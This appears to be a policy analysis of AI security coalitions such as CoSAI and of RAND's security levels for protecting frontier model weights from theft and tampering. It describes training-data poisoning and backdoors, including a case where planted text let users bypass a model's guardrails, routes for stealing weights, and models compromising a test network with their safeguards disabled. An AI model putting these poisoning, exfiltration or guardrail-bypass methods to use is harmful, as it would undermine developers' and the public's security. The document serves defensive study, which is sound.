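A scheme like this relies on customers, who can write the duties into contracts and ask for evidence. CoSAI's framework leaves penalties to contracts and regulators, but it lists the minimum evidence a customer should request. A model provider should supply documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, and an inventory of software components. A cloud provider should supply an independent security audit, a summary of penetration tests, and commitments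 on handling incidents. Only the cloud provider's list includes items that might show how well a company keeps intruders out. A company that sells its model as a finished application owes both kinds of evidence, so the gap is narrower for products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Weight theft fits this framework poorly. The framework makes the model provider accountable for documentation, testing, cryptographic signatures and "secure training infrastructure", and the last of these is the closest CoSAI comes to protecting the weights. The framework mentions model theft once, in a sample prompt that readers can give a language model to assign an owner to each of several risks. The owner of this risk is clearly the provider, and only a handful of providers can act on it. But customers have little reason to ask for evidence that the weights are safe, because their chatbots keep working after a theft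 and the losses fall on the provider and on whoever the thief later uses the model against. This leaves no one to hold the provider to account.

Google's risk map has a related limitation. It doesn't scale its controls to the value of the model or the strength of the attacker. The map describes 24 controls and lists who can implement each one. By a simple count, three are for model creators alone, six are for model consumers alone, and 15 are for both. The three specific controls against model exfiltration are among those 15, though consumers need them only if they store models. Google adds general measures against every risk, such as threat detection and adversarial testing. It gives the same advice, "Minimize internal access", to a frontier developer and to a hospital that hosts a small model for reading X-rays, although the two would need to do very different things to follow it.

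This is reasonable for a map meant to sort risks by who can deal with them. The map correctly places theft of a provider's weights outside most readers' control. CoSAI encourages organisations to start from their own role when using its Risk Map, so that they don't have to work through risks they can't affect. Few organisations are frontier developers, though, and those that are would need a far more detailed document than a general map.

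### Integrity against a state attacker

Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality, for which RAND at least supplied a framework. Much of the coalitions' output does concern integrity, but it mostly deals with files that someone alters on the way to a user. Banerjee and Aarne are thinking of attackers, above all intelligence services, who corrupt a model while its developer is still making it. So the coalitions leave out the state attacker whether the target is a model's secrecy or its integrity. This counts against explaining the gap on weight theft solely by a preference for integrity work.

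Banerjee and Aarne do include signing in their defences. To stop an attacker from training a corrupted model elsewhere and swapping it for the real one, they propose signing saved copies of the model and verifying them at each stage of development. Once the model is in service, they want the developer to regularly compare the hash of the weights on its servers with the approved hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel.

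This method does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A developer could instead keep a full record of each step, including the weights before and after, the random seeds and the batch of data. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create major storage bottlenecks and call for research into a method that scales.

Poisoned training data is a harder problem because the attacker never touches the developer's files, and the developer signs the corrupted model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour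 set off by a trigger) in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

They use this result to work out how good a data filter would have to be. At about 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents total roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, for enough to get through. A model with five trillion weights might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poison would still be only 0.00029 percent of the total. If the filter catches 99 percent, the attacker needs a tenth as much poison.

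The calculation assumes 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. Nobody has shown that, although a separate study of 24 models found that larger ones learn malicious behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. The calculation also leaves out the harmless text that a strict filter would remove, and losing that text would make the model worse.

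An attacker who knows how a developer filters its training data can design poisoned data to get through. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its filters, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass. A state that can read a developer's internal systems may therefore be able to corrupt its next model as well as copy the current one. This reverses the order of the SolarWinds attack, in which tampering opened the way to theft. Keeping the filters secret doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. A language model failed to filter out the poisoned samples from an attack called Phantom Transfer, even though the researchers had given it an exact description of how the attack worked.

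Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US standards agency, NIST, write voluntary standards with three levels of integrity protection. The levels would correspond to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5 and assume the same attacker budgets. The standards would cover records of where training data came from, approval by several people for sensitive changes, monitoring for insider threats, and checks on the weights in use. Banerjee and Aarne want the same standards to cover both integrity and confidentiality, which the draft by Thiergart and colleagues already combines at the top level.

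NIST would start with the lowest of the three levels, which addresses criminals and insiders, because the defences against states need more research before developers could use them in production. Banerjee and Aarne think that securing large training clusters at the top level will take fundamental breakthroughs, and they know of no technique that detects Phantom Transfer or similar poisoning.

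## What protecting weights from a state requires

Model signing and agent controls are mostly software, so a company can add them to systems it already runs. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service also requires changing buildings, chips, networks and hiring, and some of those changes take years.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. RAND included a method only if it found a real attack that had used it, most of the experts who commented thought such attacks likely, or several experts vouched for cases that never became public.

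| Group | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the victim has not updated |
| Misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Backdoors in encryption products |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less protected copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampered machine-learning software, distillation |
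| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job candidate |

Signing helps against a tampered machine-learning package, and agent controls help when an attacker tricks a model into running code. They do nothing about the seven physical routes to stealing weights and little about the five that work through people.

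RAND judged eight of the routes out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that has only had to fight off criminals may have no defence against them. Other routes need few resources. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also describes the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

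States also pay less for each attack than market prices suggest, because they collect zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about or hasn't fixed) and use the same ones in many operations. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

### SL3: fewer copies and fewer readers

At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Even authorised staff can't read the weights directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. They work through a restricted interface instead, for which RAND suggests three designs.

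One design lets staff use the model only through a few functions that the security team has checked. A researcher can send the model text and get text back, or run training steps, without seeing the weights. Choosing safe functions is hard. If a function returns a single weight, an engineer can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. Letting an engineer run the model with any loss function they choose (the formula that scores its errors in training) is also unsafe, because they can use it to extract the weights.

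Another design lets researchers run any code on a server that can send out very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. The last is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can work freely but can't bring in or take out electronic devices, which limits them to what they can carry away in memory or on paper. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, gives its users the full weights and so fits none of these designs.

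RAND's benchmark allows 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to enter the isolated room and 20 to make copies. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

SL3 also requires an insider threat programme. Staff with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. The developer needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, because RAND expects stronger attackers to hold more zero-days.

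### SL4: hardware that releases only answers

At SL4, RAND's recommendations no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The developer stores the weights on physically separate machines. Every outside connection runs through specialised hardware that can't execute arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests, such as running the model on a prompt.

The measure with the most expert support is confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can read them from memory at that moment. With confidential computing, the decryption and the calculation both happen inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor. RAND sets these conditions:

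- the sealed area creates the decryption key itself and never releases it;
- it runs only code that auditors have checked and the developer has signed;
- that code returns the model's answer and nothing else;
- the hardware withstands physical attack, which the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not.

Signing therefore also helps protect weights. The signature here covers the code that handles the weights, whereas the coalitions sign the weights themselves.

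Protecting weights from a state also requires changes to staffing. People with direct access are screened under a scheme comparable to the US programme for those who work with nuclear weapons. Phones stay outside, and changes to the code around the weights are held for at least 24 hours so that several people can see them. The security team grows to about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of capable state attackers. The team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors.

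### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

SL4 also requires a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The developer builds it into the hardware, for instance with cables of limited capacity, so an intruder who controls all the software can't raise the limit.

Copying out a one-terabyte file of model weights takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

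A thief may not need the whole file, though. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy that keeps only four bits of each is a quarter of the size and still works decently. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process any given input, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these two reductions shrink a terabyte to about 63 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to steal at 1 megabit per second. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model is at least ten times smaller than its file. The table shows how long the theft would take at several bandwidth limits, for the full file and for a tenth of it.

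| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's SL5 ceiling) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the full file a year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's SL3 example) | 285 years | 29 years |

The SL3 limit is the tightest because it covers a single research server, while the SL4 limit covers every outgoing connection from a protected site. The SL5 limit is a fixed amount, so for a one-terabyte model it is looser than a limit of 5 percent a year. An SL5 developer must also meet the SL4 limit, and several people review everything that leaves the isolated network.

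These limits are hard to combine with a popular public service. At four characters per token, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 simultaneous replies at 50 tokens a second each. Five percent of a terabyte a year is about 13 kilobits per second, enough for eight replies at a time from each protected site. Compressing the text would raise these figures, but not enough to serve hundreds of millions of users.

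RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it an extremely useful defence that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. RAND also conceded that limits on outgoing data might become impractical if much smaller models became dangerous.

### SL5: isolated sites

At SL5 the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers. Information rarely leaves, and only with approval from several people, and nobody enters without supervision. Software and hardware come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from the timing. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. Even if a critical fault stops the service, engineers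 can't plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose it.

In 2024 RAND concluded that no organisation could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. It also called for more research on how to serve customers at that level. Nevo later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

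An isolated site also protects only what stays inside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting know-how at the top security levels would probably disrupt daily work more than protecting weights, because ideas spread through conversations and documents. The measures they list at those levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

### A draft standard for SL5

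The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and posted to a preprint server in May, turns part of SL5 into requirements. Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Task Force grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to a technical track of 100 by the time of the draft. A separate executive track includes government representatives and decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements list a former cybersecurity director of the NSA and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

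The draft also shows that competitors can write about state theft in the open, at least at the level of requirements.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST words many controls generally and leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues quote the NIST text, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. For example, NIST lets organisations choose where to put double-door entrances, and the draft requires them at every entry and exit of the protected zones. High-security organisations already use the catalogue, so an overlay shows them what SL5 would add. By a simple count, the draft covers 43 controls in ten of NIST's families.

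| NIST control family | Controls | Example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on data leaving the systems that hold weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inspecting hardware for tampering |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that require security features in AI chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
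| Access control | 4 | Two people to authorise operations on weights |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-door entrances |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to one another |
| Program management | 1 | A programme against insider threats |

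Supply chain risk is the second-largest family, but the draft deals mainly with hardware being delivered to the developer, while the coalitions focus mainly on the models that customers receive.

The design has two nested parts. The outer part is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff work and where AI models can run research experiments in confined environments. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively.

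Hardware around each enclave limits how much data can leave, and this limit is meant to work even if every other defence fails. It relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To keep those outputs small, a developer could delete a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or release only a plan for weaker models to carry out. The draft doesn't say what the limit should be.

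Each enclave sits in one building, and no network links it directly to another enclave. People carry large data transfers on encrypted storage devices. Developers who train one model across several distant sites might therefore have to stop doing so. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some of this training could continue if the sites exchanged updates by courier once a day.

### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

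The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers measures that developers can't add at short notice. Its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Much of the value of a model that automates research would come from its use inside the company, which makes an isolated network more practical.

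Protected zones would follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, usually without windows. Shielding stops radio emissions from leaving the building, because an eavesdropper can extract information from them. Wireless devices aren't allowed inside. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre.

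Chips take longer still, because designers have to build in the security features before manufacturing starts. The draft requires AI chips that can block the host computer's access to their memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for that protection, and commercial suppliers do not aim to defend against physical attacks.

The developer also has to vet its workforce. The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company rescreens people at the top level every 13 months. Only they may enter a protected zone without an escort, and at least two have to be present.

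Thiergart and colleagues say private vetting is inherently limited and may not be enough without government help. They also ask whether it means much for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings, as the draft allows. In a 2025 conference talk (*Security*), Thiergart said government methods don't transfer directly to AI companies because official clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, and few of them would move to a remote site in the desert.

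### How secure the laboratories are now

Public estimates of the laboratories' security have changed little in a year and a half. In that talk Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the frontier companies broadly at SL3. It said Anthropic had taken two steps towards SL4 by allowing only approved programs to run and by limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforced the data limit in its network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below level 3.

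None of these estimates comes with a published test, and Thiergart's was a personal impression, but all of them place leading laboratories below a level meant to stop states. Companies have sometimes promised less than that level. Nevo noted that under its 2025 policy, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

### What is known about attempted theft

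There is no public case of a state copying frontier weights. The known incidents involve other secrets, or access to a model without a copy of it. Thiergart described in a talk a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology.

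Anthropic had several security lapses in spring 2026. In March, a misconfigured content system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview itself through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. That let the group use the model, which is different from having its weights. These lapses are some evidence about Anthropic's everyday security but little evidence about whether it could resist a state.

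The best-documented campaign against American models is the distillation that US agencies warned about in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some requests went through "transfer stations", proxy services that bypass the American companies' geographic restrictions. Anthropic announced the same month that it had disrupted attempts by Chinese firms to extract Claude's capabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

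A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped this. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to send, while a billion tokens, about four gigabytes of text, takes roughly nine hours.

The firms may have chosen distillation because the weights were too well protected, or because buying answers was easier than stealing a file. States may also have stolen weights without anyone noticing, since RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. The public record doesn't show which of these is true.

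### Attacks are getting cheaper

RAND drew up its scale of attackers in 2024, when a skilled attack needed skilled people. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened and AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

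Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI has also said that its simulated networks have no defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Safeguards would hinder an ordinary customer attempting such an attack, but a state could remove them from its own model or a stolen one.

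Even so, $168, which excludes the cost of developing the model, is well under the $1,000 that RAND allowed for an amateur's operation, and the models did work far beyond what RAND expected of amateurs. If attacks on defended networks cost about the same, a developer at SL3 could face skilled attacks from people whom RAND ranks as minor threats.

Models have also made large gains in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model had a success rate of 63 percent on easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The defences of a well-run laboratory may be closer in difficulty to Elite challenges than to AISI's simulated company.

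The pace at which AI cyber capability grows matters for a standard aimed at 2028 or 2029. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow about sevenfold between December 2026 and January 2028.

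Better hacking mostly threatens defences that depend on software having few flaws. It does less against a cable limited to 1 megabit per second. None of these tests measured whether a model could bribe an engineer or get past a guard. The protections most likely to last are therefore those that take a long time to put in place, such as isolated buildings, purpose-built chips and a vetted workforce.

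## How a consortium chooses its work

CoSAI can't build an isolated data centre or vet a laboratory's staff, but its 2024 charter leaves room for it to write about how to do both. The charter covers security risks specific to AI systems, and its first example is "stealing the model", ahead of data poisoning and prompt injection. None of CoSAI's four workstreams took on model theft.

### From the charter to the workstreams

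CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, which hosts a new project once its founders submit a charter and commit enough in dues. In its handbook for founders, OASIS Open advises them to answer "What's in it for me?" for each kind of organisation they hope to attract, and calls this the make-or-break part of the charter. CoSAI's founders promised common standards and free tools that would help developers build secure AI "regardless of their experience or budget". That offer suits a bank or a software company, but it has little to do with protecting a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service, which takes a great deal of experience and money.

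The founders also wrote the first three workstreams into the charter. The supply-chain group would find ways to record who trained a model, whether they did it securely, and whether anyone had since tampered with the model. The defenders group would work out what companies should invest in as AI models get better at hacking, and the governance group would write checklists and a scorecard for managing AI risk. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported at the launch that many companies build on open-source models because training their own costs too much, and that these models can bring vulnerabilities with them.

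CoSAI's founders described the three workstreams as examples of what members could do together, and the project's governing board can add others. Each sponsor has one vote on the board, and the Technical Steering Committee, the experts who oversee the writing, has one more. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) let a board clarify or narrow a project's scope but never widen it. Theft was in CoSAI's scope from the start, so the board could have opened a workstream on it at any time.

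In June 2025, CoSAI chose AI agents as the subject of a new workstream (*Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk*). Its reasons were partly commercial. In its principles for agents, CoSAI (2025) argued that "without trust, agents will never be widely adopted by users" and that business customers would invest only if they could avoid unacceptable risk. Nearly every sponsor sells agents, secures them or plans to use them.

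Sponsors' statements from that summer show a similar focus. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) includes comments from 23 sponsors on the first year's work. Eleven mention agents, and none mentions the theft of models. OASIS Open released the comments together with the agent principles, which probably prompted some of the mentions. Still, Google, which has frontier model weights that could be stolen, singled out agent security as an area where it wanted more work.

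### Writing and approval

Once the board has set a workstream's subject, the technical committee draws up a roadmap and volunteers do the writing. Anyone can take part for free after signing an agreement that licenses their contributions. Under the governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted a month after its launch, contributors can propose changes to their workstream's scope. A few contributors could therefore have proposed that the supply-chain workstream cover theft as well as tampering, without persuading the board to open a new workstream.

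A consortium's papers depend on volunteers, who tend to work on the subject already. The two leads of the defenders workstream came from Trend Micro and Cisco. A co-lead of the agent workstream came from Adversa AI, a startup that tests the security of agents, so a paper on agents is close to its usual work. The equivalent volunteers for a paper on weight theft would be security engineers at a handful of frontier developers, whose employers would have to give them time to write and let them publish.

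A finished draft goes through several approvals:

1. The workstream's leads secure agreement among its contributors.
2. The technical committee and the board both get five days to review the draft.
3. The technical committee votes, and more than half of all its voting members must say yes.
4. The board gets three to five days to raise objections, and a formal vote is possible.

This procedure requires most of the committee to consider a document worth releasing, so a subject that matters to only a few sponsors starts at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably small, because a sponsor with no weights to lose has little reason to block a paper that other people have written, and much of the work before the vote uses "lazy consensus", under which a proposal passes unless someone objects. The shortage of authors seems to limit papers on weight theft more than the voting does. If anyone did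 propose such a paper and fail, the record would most likely be in the technical committee's minutes, which CoSAI keeps in a public repository.

The rules of CoSAI's host, OASIS Open, also limit the work it can do. Projects must hold their official and technical discussions on publicly visible tools and archive them. Anyone who contributes to a project can appeal if the board schedules a meeting so as to exclude them. These rules are good for writing standards that outsiders will adopt, but they would make it very hard for a small group of security chiefs to compare how they guard their model weights, even if every sponsor supported it.

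### Who has a vote

Sponsors pay very different amounts for the same vote. According to CoSAI's *Join Us*, a premier sponsor pays $70,000 a year, a company with fewer than ten employees pays $2,600, and a university pays $1,300. Under OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Agreement*, a sponsor that doesn't sign the agreement licensing its contributions gets no board seat, so the board can have fewer members than there are sponsors.

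At launch, five of the 14 founding sponsors developed frontier models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later, CoSAI's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024) announced 20 more sponsors, none of them a frontier developer. This reduced frontier developers' share of sponsors from more than a third to about a seventh.

The table groups the organisations on the board by main business, based on CoSAI's 2024 and current *Leadership Team* pages. It counts Google, Microsoft and Amazon as frontier developers, although they also sell cloud services.

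| Main business | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Develops frontier models | 5 | 5 |
| Sells security products or services | 10 | 10 |
| Sells other technology or consulting | 9 | 9 |
| Mainly uses AI or builds applications on it | 4 | 3 |
| University, research institute or non-profit | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 33 |

The 2026 figures are minimums. CoSAI had more than 40 partner organisations in February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). Counting Amazon, which had a board representative in 2025, would bring the number of frontier developers to six. Some of the classifications are also debatable. IBM, NVIDIA and Cohere train their own models, and counting them as frontier developers would give eight out of 33.

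On either count, the frontier developers can't win a board vote by themselves. They have a stronger position on the technical committee, where only premier and founding sponsors have a right to a seat. By a simple count, at most 18 organisations qualify, and six of them are the frontier developers, including Amazon and Meta. A few more seats go to bodies that don't pay dues, such as OWASP.

Frontier developers have also held some leading positions. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google as a co-chair of the governing board and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as a co-chair of the technical committee. The board also includes people who know about weight security. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, has been a member since 2024. Another current member is Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular and co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights.

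Frontier developers probably never pressed for a workstream on weight theft, rather than pressing for one and being outvoted. Their share of the sponsors was largest when the founders chose the first three subjects, and theft wasn't among them. The many other sponsors influence the choice of work indirectly, because they determine who is available to write and which problems those people bring with them.

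### Work that members donate

Some of CoSAI's output started outside its workstreams. The charter allows members to contribute existing work, and the founders gave Google's Secure AI Framework as an example of what Google might contribute. Google later donated the data behind the Risk Map, and Cisco donated Project CodeGuard.

Donations get around the shortage of volunteers because the member's own staff have already done most of the work. They also make part of CoSAI's agenda depend on what a few large companies happened to build for their own purposes. CoSAI's only separate entry on copying a closed model came from a Google donation.

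A frontier developer could donate guidance on protecting weights in the same way, but none has, and the terms may put them off. CoSAI releases donated documents under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and OASIS Open's rules forbid members to delete contributed material later, although they can mark it as superseded. Wide, permanent circulation of a coding tool is good publicity for Cisco, but a laboratory that donated a description of its defences would give attackers permanent access to it.

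### Whether CoSAI left theft to the Frontier Model Forum

The charter also contains a more innocent explanation for the omission. CoSAI's founders wanted to work with other organisations "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts", and named OpenSSF, the Cloud Security Alliance, the AI Alliance (a group that promotes open-source AI), the non-profit Partnership on AI, and the Frontier Model Forum. If they had agreed that the Forum would handle weight theft, it would make sense for CoSAI to leave it out.

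The overlap in membership makes this plausible. All six members of the Forum have sponsored CoSAI, five of them as founding sponsors. The Forum already existed when they wrote CoSAI's charter, so they would have had little reason to write the same guidance twice.

Several details are evidence against a deliberate hand-over. The founders expected to cooperate with other bodies topic by topic and made the working groups responsible for arranging it. No working group had theft as its subject, so none was responsible for agreeing with the Forum on who would cover it.

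CoSAI's founders named several subjects they would leave to others and listed theft as in scope. The board could have narrowed the scope later, but the scope statement in CoSAI's papers still covers theft.

CoSAI also planned some work that overlapped with the Forum's. Its *Mission and Scope* lists responsible scaling policies among the governance workstream's proposed outputs. In these policies, a frontier developer commits to stronger safeguards, usually including better protection of its weights, as its models become more dangerous. CoSAI would have had no reason to propose them if it had left frontier security to the Forum. None of CoSAI's 14 publications since June 2025 is a policy of this kind, so the plan seems to have lapsed or stalled.

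CoSAI has generally announced its coordination with other organisations. Its board agreed unanimously in March 2025 to invite OWASP onto the technical committee, according to an email to colleagues from OWASP's Rob van der Veer, *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025). In its July 2026 review of the year, CoSAI welcomed OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance to the committee and didn't mention the Forum. CoSAI is also a charter member of MOSAIC, a group formed in May 2026 to make AI security guidance more consistent. MOSAIC's other members include NIST and two OWASP projects, according to CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026).

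The two bodies may have an informal understanding, since people from the same companies take part in both and need not write down what they assume. Most likely, the frontier developers regarded weight theft as their own business, to deal with in the Forum or alone, and the other sponsors never asked them about it. The work would then have been divided without any agreement, and nobody would have checked whether the other side was doing it.

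### How OpenSSF and the Open Secure AI Alliance differ

In CoSAI, the sponsors' board decides which workstreams exist. In OpenSSF, according to its *Organizational structure overview*, working groups report to a technical council and can continue indefinitely, while smaller special interest groups have a limited life and can report to a working group. This gives OpenSSF's engineers more say over what to work on than CoSAI's, but most of them come from open-source software, where the code is public and the usual worry is that someone will tamper with it.

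The Open Secure AI Alliance's commitment to open models and open weights settled much of its agenda before members voted on anything. When *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported the launch in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. By early August the alliance had more than 120 members and had proposed its SAFE guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Its website has a section for requests for comments, which are drafts published for outsiders to criticise.

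## What members gain from each kind of work

If frontier developers never asked CoSAI for a workstream on weight theft, the simplest explanation is commercial. Guidance on signed models and safe agents helps sponsors sell, while protecting weights from a state is expensive and slows research. These incentives explain quite well why developers spend less on security than the public would want, but they explain the lack of papers on weight theft less well, because papers cost little to produce.

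### Guidance that helps sponsors sell

A bank considering an AI product will usually send the seller a list of security questions. In its 2025 paper for defenders, CoSAI advises buyers to add questions about AI, such as how the seller manages versions of open-source models and what it does when a model produces harmful output. Without a shared standard for good answers, cautious buyers wait, and sellers have to satisfy each buyer separately instead of answering once.

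Many buyers are in this position. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37 percent of organisations had a way to evaluate the security of AI tools before using them, although 66 percent expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year.

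CoSAI's defenders paper openly makes a commercial case near the start: "Enterprises urgently need AI security products to close widening capability gaps." That may well be true, but many of CoSAI's sponsors are security vendors, who would want readers to believe it. The same paper warns that every AI tool a company deploys for defence gives attackers something more to attack, and it advises starting with low-risk uses where people check the results. Sales material would leave out those cautions, so commercial interest seems to influence which subjects CoSAI picks more than what it says about them.

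Competitors can also share this kind of work without giving much away. A signature on a model file is only useful if the buyer's software can read it, so a company gains when its rivals adopt the same format. But when rivals copy a laboratory's defences, they gain and the laboratory gets nothing directly.

### What protection against a state costs

Public cost estimates for SL5 are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but he stressed that the estimate wasn't well calibrated. Nevo's essay for the think tank IFP put the price of full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. If they cost $30 billion and lasted 20 years, that would be $1.5 billion a year, excluding staff and electricity.

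Securing model weights also takes time. Gekker and colleagues think laboratories could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years with government help. Counting from 2026, that means 2031 at the earliest, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force's target.

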